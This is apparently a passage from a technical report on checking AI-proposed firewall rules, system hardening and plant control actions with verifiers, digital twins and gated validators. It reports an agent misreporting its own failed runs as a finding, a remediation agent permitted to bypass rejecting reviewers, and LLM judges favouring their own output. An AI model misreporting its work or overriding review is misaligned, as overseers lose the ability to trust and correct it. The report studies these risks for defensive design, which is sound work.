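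If the pump rule linked to the traffic recording, the reviewer could easily check that no other machine used port 502 in 30 days. But that claim is true, so checking it would only increase the reviewer's confidence. The proposal would be more useful if it noted that the recording contains no failover and that the system has no failover procedure on file, because the reviewer would then know what to find out.

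Statements of uncertainty have mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a short reminder that AI can be wrong made people less likely to adopt its errors. In the phishing experiment, however, many analysts missed the threat even though they knew the agent's error rate. Knowing that one verdict in 20 is wrong doesn't help anyone identify which one, and people will probably soon stop reading a warning that appears on every ticket.

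Deliberately inserted errors could keep reviewers alert when real ones are too rare to do so. According to Stein, aviation training that includes deliberate automation failures reduces automation bias more than a warning that the automation might fail, although some bias remains. A plant could copy the phishing experiment by taking a sound proposal, changing one detail and adding a plausible explanation. Someone could also change "85 percent of systems" to "all systems" in an AI-drafted compliance report and see whether the reviewer notices before signing.

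When reviewers are tested with planted errors, a planted firewall rule must never reach live equipment, so the software that applies changes has to block it even if every reviewer approves it. A small test also gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors in a year, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 78 percent. The test will also contain only the kinds of flaw that staff already know to look for. If the person planting the errors doesn't know about a standby server, for example, the test won't include errors that depend on knowing about it.

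Adding a second reader from another discipline has the strongest rationale but the least direct evidence. None of the experiments above compared pairs of reviewers from different disciplines with pairs from the same one. In the arithmetic example, a second security analyst would leave about 10 flawed suggestions. A control engineer who found half of the 10 hidden flaws, but neither of the 2 visible ones the first analyst had missed, would leave 7, though this gain would disappear if the engineer read only the ticket.

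Reviewers also need to know what they are personally accountable for. Experiments that Stein cites found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they felt personally accountable, while just having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. If two people simply sign a form under "approved", each can rely on the other. The utility could instead ask the security analyst to sign that the rule closes the weakness, and the control engineer to sign a list of every machine that must reach the pump controller, including when the primary server is down.

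## Checking network settings and compliance reports by software

Once a control engineer has listed every machine that must reach a pump controller, software can compare each proposed firewall rule with that list before anyone applies the rule. The software checks every rule equally thoroughly, while a tired reviewer may check the two-hundredth less carefully than the first. But the list must be in a form the software can read, and if it omits a necessary connection, the software will not detect a rule that blocks it.

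### Syntax, policy and reachability

The simplest check is whether the device would accept the new configuration. A parser finds misspelled commands, and a slightly deeper check finds rules that refer to undefined address groups. Large models now make few of these errors.

A policy check compares the configuration with the owner's written rules. For example, Batfish, an open-source program that analyses network configurations, can confirm that staff can log in to a device only over an encrypted connection. A utility could add its own rule, such as a ban on firewalls that let every address send Modbus commands to a PLC.

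A reachability check determines which machines can communicate when all the rules and routes between them apply together. The rules on two firewalls can each comply with policy but together prevent a server from reaching its controller.

The pump rule's syntax is correct, and the rule would pass most policy checks because security policies mostly list what a network must block. Blocking the standby server even makes the utility look more compliant. A reachability check can find the flaw, but only if someone has specified that the standby server needs to reach the PLC.

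### From configuration files to a model

Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, describe how Batfish does this in four stages:

1. It translates each device's configuration into a common format, so that rules from different makers become comparable.
2. It simulates how the devices exchange routes, and computes where each of them would send or drop each packet.
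3. It searches for packets that violate a stated requirement, such as "web traffic from A must reach B".
4. It returns an example of a violation and the configuration lines that cause it.

The search represents whole sets of packets as logical formulas, so it doesn't have to try billions of addresses one by one. Batfish can analyse a network of thousands of devices within minutes. It works from the configuration files alone and sends nothing to the live network, so it can't cause the kind of accident that a ping sweep can.

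A worked example in Batfish's tutorial *Provably safe ACL and firewall rule changes* shows why the comparison has to cover traffic outside the intended change. An engineer wants to let one group of machines send web traffic to a block of 32 addresses. The first check confirms that the firewall doesn't already permit this traffic, and the second confirms that the new rule permits all of it. According to the tutorial, engineers typically stop there. The third check looks for any other traffic that the old and new configurations treat differently. It finds some because the engineer typed /26 instead of /27, which opened 64 addresses instead of 32.

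The proof applies to the model, and a real device may behave differently. Brown and colleagues found that most discrepancies came from undocumented behaviour, such as what a router does when its configuration refers to a routing policy that doesn't exist. Batfish also may not support all of a plant's devices. A 2018 list of the devices it supports includes ones from Cisco, Juniper and Palo Alto Networks but none from specialist makers of industrial firewalls. NP-View, which Dragos has bought, is made for industrial networks and uses firewall, router and switch configurations to map the permitted paths. Dragos' *Network Perception Acquisition Strengthens Industrial Cyber Defense* says NP-View does this without extra hardware or changes to the plant's settings.

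Checks based on addresses and ports also cannot distinguish reading data from sending commands, so they would pass the rule that lets the historian control the pump as well as read data from it.

### The pump rule as sets

Suppose 250 addresses at the utility can reach the pump controller through the firewall. Let P be the set of connections to port 502 that the firewall permits before the change, P′ the set it permits afterwards, and R the set the plant requires.

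- P contains 250 connections, one from each address.
- P′ contains one, from the primary control server.
- P \ P′, the connections in P that are not in P′, contains the other 249.

The change is acceptable if it removes nothing the plant requires, that is, if R ∩ (P \ P′) is empty.

If someone builds R from the 30-day recording, R contains only the primary server's connection, so the verifier correctly calculates that the intersection is empty and passes the rule. If R also contains the standby's connection, so does the intersection, and the verifier reports the standby's address before anyone applies the rule.

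The wording of the requirement also matters. Brown and colleagues point out that "set A of hosts should reach set B" could mean that every host in A must reach B, or that at least one must. If a utility writes that "the control servers must reach the pump controller", the flawed rule passes under the second reading because the primary server can still reach the controller.

Batfish can also check that connections survive the failure of any single link or device. This check would not normally test failover, because the model would not show that the standby takes over the primary's work. The standby would appear as one more machine without access to the PLC.

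*Differential Network Analysis*, by Zhang, Gember-Jacobson and colleagues, proposes another approach, which needs no list of requirements: calculating which pairs of machines could communicate before a change but not after it. For the pump rule, this would list all 249 lost connections, most of them from addresses that no machine uses. The standby server is missing from the inventory, so it would be listed without a name, but an engineer who knew its address might notice it.

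A readable summary of the differences would help. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool that calculates exactly which requests a cloud access policy allows and uses an LLM to simplify the description. The tool discards the LLM's version if it differs too much from the calculated one. In their user study, accuracy in reviewing policy changes rose from 39 to 93 percent on the hardest sub-task. The reviewer still has to know what the organisation needs, because the tool only describes what a policy does.

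LLM tools that write access policies have the same limitation. The guarantees of *RAISE* (2026) cover only "the specified verification plans". *AutoCedar* (2026) starts one step earlier, by turning an organisation's written intentions into a plan it can check and linking each source sentence to the resulting checks and rules. At the utility, this method could turn the failover procedure's sentence about the standby server into a required connection, but only if someone first supplied the procedure.

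### A rule that never applies

Because many firewalls apply the first matching rule, rule order needs its own check. In an example configuration from Batfish's documentation, line 670 permits all traffic from the address 166.146.58.184. Line 540 blocks every address from 166.144.0.0 to 166.159.255.255, which includes that one, so line 670 never takes effect. A reviewer who reads only line 670 would conclude that the machine has access. Batfish finds such lines automatically and reports when the earlier rule has the opposite effect.

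In *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025), Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues examined 11,088 rule lists on a university campus and found that 37.7 percent contained overlapping rules with opposite effects. Many of these overlaps were harmless, such as a rule that admits one machine followed by a rule that blocks all the others. The share was 18.6 percent when they excluded cases where one rule covered all the traffic covered by the other.

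The team's remedy, Clarify, has the LLM write the new rule on its own, then asks the user questions to decide where to put it. It finds traffic that would be treated differently depending on which of two positions the rule took, and shows the user both results. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining positions, so a new rule that overlaps with 100 others would need about seven questions. So far the prototype compares only the top and bottom of the list. At the utility, a question might be whether a particular address should reach the pump controller, and a user who had never heard of the standby server could easily answer no.

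### When the LLM revises its own configuration

A program can return the verifier's findings to the LLM and ask for a corrected version, so that a person doesn't have to handle every error. Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-4 in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, copying the messages to and from ChatGPT by hand because they had not built an automatic system. Translating one router's configuration from Cisco's format to Juniper's took about 20 messages that a program could have generated and two that needed a person. A routing policy for seven routers took 12 messages that a program could have generated and two that needed a person.

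GPT-4 sometimes fixed one error and introduced another, or brought back an error it had already fixed. It also confused "all of these conditions" with "any of these conditions" and did not correct the mistake when given a counterexample. Feedback about the whole network made GPT-4 alternate between two wrong strategies, and feedback about a single router worked better.

Later research uses much larger networks. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 231 faulty networks of 20 to 754 devices each. Each model received the configuration files and a list of broken requirements. The best model, GPT-5.2, fully repaired 25.5 percent of the networks without breaking anything else.

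Their two main scores count requirements. If F is the number that a repair restores, U the number it leaves broken and N the number it newly breaks, then

fix score = F / (F + U + N), and regression rate = N / (F + U + N).

If a fault breaks 100 connections and a model restores 60 of them but breaks ten others, its fix score is 60/110, or 55 percent, and its regression rate is 10/110, or 9 percent. GPT-5.2 had the highest fix score, 57.8 percent, and a regression rate of 8.6 percent. Claude 4.5 Opus had a lower fix score (44.2 percent), but it might have been the better choice for a plant because its regression rate was only 3.5 percent and it fully repaired almost as many networks.

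In that test, each model had to produce its repair without feedback from the verifier. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) let models look up files, edit step by step and, in some runs, call the verifier as they worked.

| Model | Verifier feedback during the work | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 45.2% | 4.4% |
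| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 20.0% | 2.9% |

Feedback reduced the damage from both models but made GPT-5 mini repair less, possibly because it became more cautious. GPT-5 mini lost 4.4 points of fix score and avoided 3.1 points of regression, so feedback is worthwhile if breaking a working connection is more than about 1.4 times as bad as leaving a broken one unrepaired, as it usually is in a plant. Current models are considerably stronger, so the fix scores are probably out of date.

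The list of requirements is harder to reproduce in a plant, because both experiments extracted it automatically from a correct network. If the utility extracted its requirements from its present firewall settings, all 250 connections would count as required, and the verifier would reject any rule that tightened access. If it extracted them from the traffic recording, the list would omit the standby. The LLM keeps revising until the verifier stops reporting violations, so the loop will tend to produce a rule that satisfies the list, whether or not the list is correct.

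Some designs limit the LLM's role instead. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* has the LLM translate a plain-English request into a structured form, which ordinary software validates, compiles into each firewall maker's commands and verifies. In *NetInspector* (2026), the LLM can request missing network data instead of guessing. That helps when the data exist, but the utility's system had no record of the standby, so nothing would prompt the LLM to request data about it.

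### SHIELDS and the security settings of computers

The same kind of loop can change settings inside a computer. Hamara, Horne and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELDS*, built a system that brings Linux machines into line with the US military's configuration guides. A conventional scanner, OpenSCAP, first lists every setting that departs from the guide. Four LLM agents then divide the work:

- The Triage Agent decides which findings are safe to fix automatically. A fixed filter removes those that involve disk partitions and file systems, since an error there can make a machine unbootable.
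- The Remedy Agent inspects the machine, proposes a fix and carries it out.
- The Review Agent assesses whether the fix would work.
- The QA Agent assesses whether it would harm the rest of the system.

The Remedy Agent is supposed to act only if both reviewers approve. OpenSCAP then rescans for that one finding. If the scan fails, the result goes into the next attempt, with a maximum of three attempts. The scan result doesn't depend on an LLM, so the Remedy Agent can't declare its own work successful.

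Hamara and colleagues tested six models on three virtual machines with different numbers of problems. The table gives the share of findings fixed after three passes.

| Model | Small machine | Medium machine | Large machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 30.8% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| Mercury 2 | 25.0% | 52.5% | 72.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.8% | 38.7% | 59.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.7% | 43.3% | 32.0% |
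| Nemotron 3 Super | 30.8% | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| Trinity Large | 36.4% | 36.1% | 24.7% |

The best result was 110 of 150 findings fixed, or 73.3 percent. Hamara and colleagues suggest that the large machine had more mechanical problems, such as wrong file permissions. They also say that it started with about 250 findings, but do not explain why the results count only 150. If the other 100 stayed unfixed, the share fixed is 44 percent. The largest model, Trinity Large, did worst on the large machine, and the team suspects that skill in using tools mattered more than model size.

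The safety review is weaker than the design suggests. The Remedy Agent gets three review attempts, and if the reviewer rejects all of them, its instructions are to "proceed with your best plan". Bilal and colleagues argue that the checks between an AI agent and a live system should be impossible to bypass, but this one can be bypassed. In each test, one model played all four roles, so the reviewers could easily miss the same problems as the Remedy Agent. The rescan checks whether the setting matches the guide, but not whether the computer still works properly.

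On a plant's control server, that last gap would matter most. The QA Agent's instructions list remote login, audit logging and the firewall as critical services. They would also need to list the program that polls the PLCs and the one that sends data to the operators' screens. The guide would need exceptions, such as for idle-screen locks, and a fix that restarts the computer would have to wait for a maintenance window.

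Repeated attempts are also unsuitable for a running plant, because the Remedy Agent learns partly from commands that fail. Each experiment began with a clean copy of the virtual machine, and Hamara and colleagues list a formal rollback system as future work. Until one exists, a plant could make these attempts on a copy of the server. SHIELDS collects its successful fixes in a script, which a control engineer could review and test before applying it to the real machine. A PLC would need a different system, because it normally has no Linux command line.

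None of these checks would catch the flaw in the pump example. A scanner would find the firewall running and the rule in place, and the QA Agent would find every service on its list healthy.

### Security rules for a power system

*Towards Safety and Security Testing of Cyberphysical Power Systems by Shape Validation* (Geiger, Hacker and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check the design of a whole installation, including how measurements travel through it. The method represents the equipment as simple facts, such as "this computer is in this subnet" and "this firewall permits traffic from this subnet to that one". A program then applies rules to derive more facts. For example, two computers are connected if a firewall permits traffic between their subnets. The program repeats this until it finds no new facts, then checks whether the data satisfies a set of constraints, called shapes.

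Their first test case forbids any connection between an office computer and an operational one. They write that a misconfigured firewall rule gave attackers access to control equipment in the 2015 attacks on Ukraine's power system.

In the second case, in January 2019, the frequency of continental Europe's power grid deviated significantly and the French operator disconnected about 1.7 gigawatts of industrial load. A controller had relied on three measurements that its owners believed to be independent. Two of them passed through the same substation, and both froze when a communication line to it failed. A check of individual settings would have missed the problem, because every link could have been correctly configured. The shape requires each pair of measurements to be independent.

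That case also shows that a formal rule can be wrong. In the paper's text, two measurements are independent if no station forwards both. The printed rule requires only that some station forwards the first but not the second, and that another forwards the second but not the first. Two measurements that left through different stations and then met at a shared substation would count as independent under the printed rule, although losing the substation would stop both.

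The program also treats any fact missing from its data as false. If nobody has entered the standby server, the validation runs as if the utility has none. Geiger and colleagues partly address this with shapes that test whether the data are complete. The utility could write one that requires every control server to have either a named standby or a signed statement that it has none. A second shape could require each standby to reach every controller that its primary reaches. The first would have required someone to state whether the server had a standby, which nobody had asked, and the second would then have rejected the pump rule.

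The published tests use two deliberately simple scenarios, so they can't show how much work describing a real grid would take or how often the data would be wrong.

### Tracing the statements in a report

Checking an AI-drafted report means checking statements rather than settings, so each statement should link to a record that someone can open. *AspisAI* links a clause of a standard to the rule that tests it, and that rule to the exact property of the evidence. An auditor can follow these links in either direction and find, for example, the one database that lacks secure login. In the paper's worked example, a single set of evidence answers requirements in three standards. This saves work, but an error in that evidence would also appear in three reports.

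Compliance reports on an AI system's own actions need to draw on records of what happened as well as on settings. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) links the risk of autonomous remediation in a security-monitoring product to four kinds of evidence: logs of the AI's decisions, records of human approval, a test report for the emergency stop, and a playbook for undoing changes.

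In *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL*, Muth and Margraf (2026) measured where errors enter a compliance report generated by software. Their system reads a written description of an invented water utility and produces a security plan and an assessment report without scanning anything. An LLM extracts the list of equipment, and ordinary programs then look up vulnerabilities in official databases. None of the vulnerability entries were fabricated, and the system found 90 percent of the vulnerabilities it should have. But 12.5 percent of the items the LLM extracted were wrong, so 8.5 percent of the findings were genuine vulnerabilities that did not apply to the utility.

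Reviewers should therefore start with the equipment list, where one wrong entry can affect everything after it. The system's urgency score shows how:

urgency = max(CVSS, 5) × criticality × exposure + threat bonus.

A vulnerability with a CVSS score of 4 on an internal PLC gets a score of 5 × 1.5 × 1 = 7.5 before any bonus for known attacks. If the LLM has mistaken the PLC for a support computer, the criticality falls from 1.5 to 1 and the score falls to 5, even though the database entry and the arithmetic are still correct.

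Software can also compare a whole document with a trusted description of the network. In *Reverse Engineering Compliance*, Muth and Margraf (2026) extract the equipment and connections from an existing security document and link each item to its paragraph. The program then finds items that the document omits and items that it lists but the trusted description doesn't include. If the trusted description comes from the utility's network drawings, the program finds that the document omits the standby server. If it comes from the 30-day recording, the server is missing from both the description and the document, so the comparison finds nothing wrong. The method assumes that the trusted description is correct and doesn't test whether a protection works.

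An independent scan, made with a different tool and preferably from a different list of equipment, can confirm some statements but not others.

| Statement in the report | Record to trace it to | What a scan can confirm | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every PLC has the latest patch | Firmware versions and the supplier's advisories | The version on each device that answers | The state of devices missing from the list |
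| Only the primary server can send commands to the pump controller | Firewall configuration | That the firewall blocks the other addresses tested | That no other machine will need access |
| A person approved every AI-proposed change | Change records | That the current settings match the approved ones | Whether the approver examined the change |
| The plant can restore its controllers from backup | Report of a restoration test | That the backup files exist | That a restored controller would run the process |

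In a plant, even the second column from the right may be hard to fill in because an active scan can disturb old equipment, so the owner may have to rely on configuration files and on tests during a shutdown.

A scan would make the pump rule look better than it is. A probe from the standby server's address would find port 502 blocked, and the report could truthfully cite this result as evidence that the rule works.

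## Checking the effect of an action on the physical process

Software that checks firewall rules can show which machines may send commands to a pump, but it can't predict what those commands will do to the water. A command can come from an authorised machine, have the right format and stay within its permitted range, but still empty a tank or shut down a plant.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated chemical plant where LLM agents respond to faults. Vapour from a distillation column condenses and collects in a drum. Some of the liquid returns to the column, and the rest leaves as product. When the drum leaked, an agent lowered its target liquid level. The command was valid because every target the agent may choose is above the level at which the safety system shuts the plant down. But the controller lowers the level by pumping out more product, so the drum drained faster.

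With the agent, the plant shut down at about minute 23 of the simulation, compared with about minute 46 without it. The leak began at minute 10, so the agent cut the time available for a repair from about 36 minutes to about 13.

An agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still choose a harmful action, so Misra and colleagues assess the diagnosis and the action separately. In their scheme, a correct diagnosis doesn't excuse a harmful action.

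### The simulated plant and its agents

The plant in OperAItor makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour in a reactor that feeds the distillation column. It has eight control loops, 22 alarms and five pairs of pumps, with one pump in each pair on standby. Eleven automatic safety functions protect the plant, and six of them shut it down.

The agents work above these systems. They can change a set point, reduce the feed, start a standby pump, open an emergency vent, turn on emergency cooling or do nothing. They can't alter or override the safety functions, which respond to the true state of the process even when an ordinary sensor is wrong.

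When a fault appears, a monitoring program passes the unusual readings to a diagnosis stage, which ranks the likely causes. A search program retrieves facts about the equipment involved, and an LLM proposes up to three commands. Ordinary software rejects any that are malformed or out of range, and the rest go to a validator. If the validator rejects them, the LLM receives the reasons and can try again, with at most four proposals per decision.

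The diagnosis is often wrong. A simple program ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 test scenarios, and the small OpenAI model GPT-5 nano did so in 15. A validator therefore has to deal with responses that would be sensible if the diagnosis were correct, as well as bad responses to a correctly diagnosed fault.

### A second LLM as judge

The easiest validator to build is a second call to the same LLM. It receives the proposed commands, the current readings, the diagnosis and the retrieved facts. Its instructions are to consider whether the action addresses the suspected fault, moves the process in the right direction, keeps it away from the safety limits and is proportionate. It accepts or rejects the proposal and gives its reasons. If it rejects every attempt, the system sends no new command and the ordinary controls keep running.

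An LLM judge needs no mathematical model of the plant, and with GPT-5 nano, adding the judge raised the average time per decision only from 8 to 20 seconds. But the judge has to infer physical effects from text. In the leaking drum example, it would have to infer that a lower target makes the controller pump out more product. It also reads the same diagnosis as the LLM that proposed the action, so a wrong diagnosis can mislead both.

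### A simulation of the next 30 minutes

A digital twin is a simulation of the plant that predicts what an action would do. In OperAItor it works like this:

1. It copies the current state of the plant, including any faults.
2. It simulates the next 30 minutes with the proposed action and again with no action.
3. It approves the proposal if the process returns to acceptable conditions and stays there for at least two minutes, without crossing a safety limit or raising a new serious alarm.
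4. If no proposal achieves this, it ranks the ones it has. Any outcome without a shutdown ranks above any with one, and a later shutdown ranks above an earlier one. The best proposal goes ahead if it improves on doing nothing, and the agent makes another decision ten minutes later.

The fourth step is used often. In one part of the experiment, the first proposal passed the twin's check in only 3 percent of decisions. For the leaking drum, the twin selected a plan that reduced the feed and raised the target temperature at the top of the column. The column then needed less reflux, and enough liquid stayed in the drum until the leak ended.

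In another scenario, the valve that vents hydrogen from the reactor gradually lost capacity. Agents without a validator, and agents with an LLM judge, repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure target. The plant stopped at about minute 237 without a validator and minute 246 with an LLM judge, though the valve was working again by then. Selecting actions with the twin kept the plant running, but its 30-minute simulation could still miss a harmful effect that takes an hour to develop.

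### Fixed gates

The third method, ADMIT, uses a fixed series of checks called gates. The LLM must submit each proposal with a structured record of its evidence, the danger it is addressing, the checks it has made and its reasons.

| Gate | What it checks | A proposal that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| T0: record | The record is complete and its references are valid | Bypassing a safety function |
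| T1: evidence | The cited evidence exists in a trusted log and supports this kind of action | Turning on emergency cooling without readings that justify it |
| T2: hazard | The record identifies the relevant danger | Treating a draining drum only as a product quality problem |
| T3: authority and procedure | The LLM may take this action in the plant's current state and has followed the required steps | Changing a set point without verifying the measurement |
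| T4: consequence | A 30-minute simulation stays within safety limits and doesn't lose too much safety margin | Raising the column's pressure almost to the shutdown limit |

Software compiles the trusted log from readings, alarms and equipment states, and links the entries so that later tampering is detectable. The LLM's own diagnosis doesn't count as evidence. This is an advantage over the LLM judge, which can accept a proposal because it fits a mistaken diagnosis.

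The requirements depend on the action. Opening the emergency vent, for example, needs evidence about the pressure and a recovery plan. After an emergency shutdown, the gates block all set-point changes.

One failure at any gate disqualifies the proposal, however good the rest of it is. Misra and colleagues do calculate an overall score, but only for actions that pass all five gates:

score = 0.15 × evidence + 0.15 × hazard + 0.20 × authority and procedure + 0.30 × consequence + 0.20 × usefulness.

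Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose an action is perfect except that the LLM has no authority to take it. If the score alone decided, that action would get 0.80 and rank above a permitted action that gets 0.75 on every part. Under the gate rule, it gets no score and isn't ranked.

T4 measures how close the process comes to a safety limit. For a quantity with an upper limit, such as pressure, the margin is

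m = (L − s) / (L − s₀),

where L is the limit, s is the predicted value and s₀ is the normal value. For a quantity with a lower limit, such as a tank level, it is (s − L) / (s₀ − L). The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. T4 takes the lowest margin of any monitored quantity during the 30 minutes. It rejects a proposal that crosses a limit, or whose lowest margin is more than 0.2 below the lowest margin with no action.

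In the simulated column, the normal pressure is 1.00 bar and the plant shuts down at 1.35 bar. Suppose pressure is the quantity closest to its limit and would peak at 1.14 bar with no action. The margin is then (1.35 − 1.14) / 0.35 = 0.60. An action that raises the peak to 1.245 bar reduces the margin to 0.30, so T4 rejects it even though it would not cause a shutdown. An action that raises the peak to 1.19 bar leaves a margin of about 0.46 and passes.

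T4 can be stricter than the digital twin. Suppose the plant will shut down in 10 minutes if nobody acts, and a proposal would delay the shutdown until 25 minutes from now. The twin can apply the proposal because a later shutdown is better. T4 rejects it because the process still crosses the limit, although the extra 15 minutes might give someone time to make a repair.

Gates T0 to T3 need no simulation, so they are faster and easier to build, but they can't detect a physical effect that no rule covers. An LLM could lower the target of a leaking drum and still pass all four gates if it cited the falling level, identified the danger and followed the procedure.

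Misra and colleagues use fixed software rather than an LLM as the main judge because it gives the same verdict every time it checks the same record under the same rules. The rules still depend on engineering judgement. If a plant's procedures are incomplete or its safety limits are wrong, the gates will repeat those errors.

Vyas and Mercangöz also gave the gates 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals, and the gates blocked 12 of them. Four failed at T0 for trying to bypass a safety function, six at T1 for lack of evidence, and two at T3 for skipping required steps. They don't explain why the gates didn't block the other eight. The gates may lack some rules, or the test may be flawed, and plant operators would need to know which before relying on the gates.

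### The results of 500 runs

The experiment used ten scenarios with one fault and ten with two or three. The faults included failed pumps, a stuck heater, a leaking drum, a misleading pressure sensor and the loss of cooling to the condenser. Vyas and Mercangöz tested four LLMs with no validator, the judge, the twin, gates T0 to T3, or all five gates.

In the first 100 runs, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault persisted. In the other 400, all four models decided once when the fault appeared and again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped.

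| Model and timing of decisions | No validator | LLM judge | Digital twin | Gates T0–T3 | Gates T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, after new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, after new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

With no agents and nobody else correcting the faults, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. Even the worst combination did better than that. The experiment didn't compare the agents with human operators, who would normally respond to faults, for instance by starting the standby pump when the main one failed.

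When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, validation seemed to matter a lot. The twin and gates T0 to T3 each reduced the number of shutdowns from nine to five. The judge increased the number to 11 because it accepted some proposals that led to shutdowns and rejected others that could have helped.

When GPT-5 nano acted only after new events, most of that difference disappeared, possibly because an agent with fewer turns has fewer chances to upset the process. However, the two sets of runs also used different diagnosis methods and gave the LLM different feedback, so timing may not fully explain the change.

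The many sevens in the table probably reflect the difficulty of the scenarios. Most combinations failed in each of seven scenarios, four with a loss of condenser cooling and three with a leaking drum. In a separate analysis of the cooling failures, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its safety limits, so the right response was to escalate. In such a case, a validator can reject bad proposals but can't find a good one.

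Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest open model, gained the most from the gates. Its stops fell from 13 with no validator to seven with gates T0 to T3. Much of that gain probably didn't come from blocking dangerous commands. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, Llama did nothing without a validator, but with the gates it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. Having to fill in a structured record and getting specific feedback on it may have helped the model find a useful action.

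This could also explain why the twin helped Llama so little. The twin can only select from the actions the LLM proposes, so if the LLM never proposes starting the standby pump, the twin can't select that action, even with perfect forecasts.

For Qwen3 8B, gates T0 to T3 did slightly worse than no validator, with eight stops instead of seven. Vyas and Mercangöz don't identify the cause. The system takes no new action if the LLM can't produce an acceptable record in four attempts, so it can reject a good command because the record is faulty. A difference of one scenario could also be chance.

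### How much weight the results can bear

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario. With GPT-5 nano, stops fell from nine to five, which at best means that the outcome changed in four scenarios and improved in all of them. If the validator had no effect and each change were a coin toss, all four would go the same way one time in eight. For Llama's fall from 13 stops to seven, the figure is one in 32. The evidence that the gates helped Llama is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for the rest of the table is weak.

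All four LLMs were small and are now old. A current large model would probably make fewer bad proposals, leaving less for a validator to catch. But even a larger model with more information may still make some. In a follow-up on six difficult scenarios, the team gave GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini extra information about the plant. In several runs, both kept proposing more reflux while the drum was draining.

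The digital twin was unrealistically accurate because it used the same equations as the simulated plant and started from the plant's true state. A real twin has to start from sensor readings. In one scenario, the reactor's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, and the first safety limit is 1.0 bar above the normal pressure. A twin that started from this reading could predict that the pressure would stay well below the limit when the reactor had already passed it.

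The simulation also paused while the agents and validators worked. With the digital twin, Mistral 7B took an average of 405 seconds (6.75 minutes) per decision. If the reflux pump fails and nobody acts, the plant stops after about 6.9 minutes. Without the pause, about nine seconds would remain to detect the fault and start the standby pump. GPT-5 nano with gates T0 to T3 took 28 seconds, which is fast enough for that fault. Better hardware would reduce these times, but a plant should measure the whole delay before relying on any validator.

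Vyas and Mercangöz also helped create ADMIT, so they were comparing their own method with the alternatives. Their co-authors on ADMITBench work for a company, Refiant. An independent test would therefore be useful, although the team reports the results in which the gates did badly and has published the records of every run.

The economic results add little to the number of shutdowns, which depends on fewer assumptions. The team calculated that the best combination saved $265,000 across the 20 scenarios, but about 90 percent of the potential saving came from an assumed charge of $20,000 per shutdown.

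### Why a model may misjudge its own proposals

The LLM judge was the least helpful validator in OperAItor. Compared with no validator, it increased the number of stops in two of the five rows, reduced it in one and left it unchanged in the other two. As in SHIELDS, the same model made and reviewed each proposal, so it could easily miss the same flaw both times.

More capable models can also misjudge their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round of these tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding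 about the models. An agent in a plant could similarly mistake a pressure change caused by its own command for a new fault.

An LLM judge may also favour its own work, so in a plant it could reject an engineer's correction and keep its own flawed plan. More capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more biased, in a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found that all of them favoured their own output to some degree, and that models based on Qwen tended to favour one another. A plant that wants an independent judge should therefore choose a model from a different family.

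Some of this apparent favouritism is uncertainty, because a model that can't identify which of two answers is correct may pick its own without generally preferring its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each judge with models of similar ability. With this correction, the average measured bias almost disappeared on a set of mathematics problems, but seven of 11 models still showed a significant bias on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

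The two causes need different remedies. Better evidence, such as a simulation of the proposed action, could help an uncertain judge, but a judge that favours its own work needs to be replaced with one from another model family.

None of these studies tested judges on industrial commands. They show that self-preference is a risk, but not that it caused the extra shutdowns. The judge in OperAItor also rejected useful proposals, which self-preference alone wouldn't explain.

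### From operating commands to security changes

The agents in OperAItor started pumps and changed set points. They didn't write firewall rules, install patches or change accounts, so the shutdown counts don't directly measure how well these validators would check security advice. The methods can still be partly reused to check such advice.

A process simulation is most useful when a security change has an immediate physical effect. Suppose the invented water utility wants to update its pump controller's firmware, which would stop the pump for ten minutes. The tank normally stands at 4 metres and must not fall below 1 metre. During the day, the level drops 10 centimetres a minute while the pump is off, so the update would lower it to 3 metres. The margin would be (3 − 1) / (4 − 1), or about 0.67, compared with 1 if the utility does nothing. T4 would reject the update because the margin falls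 by more than 0.2.

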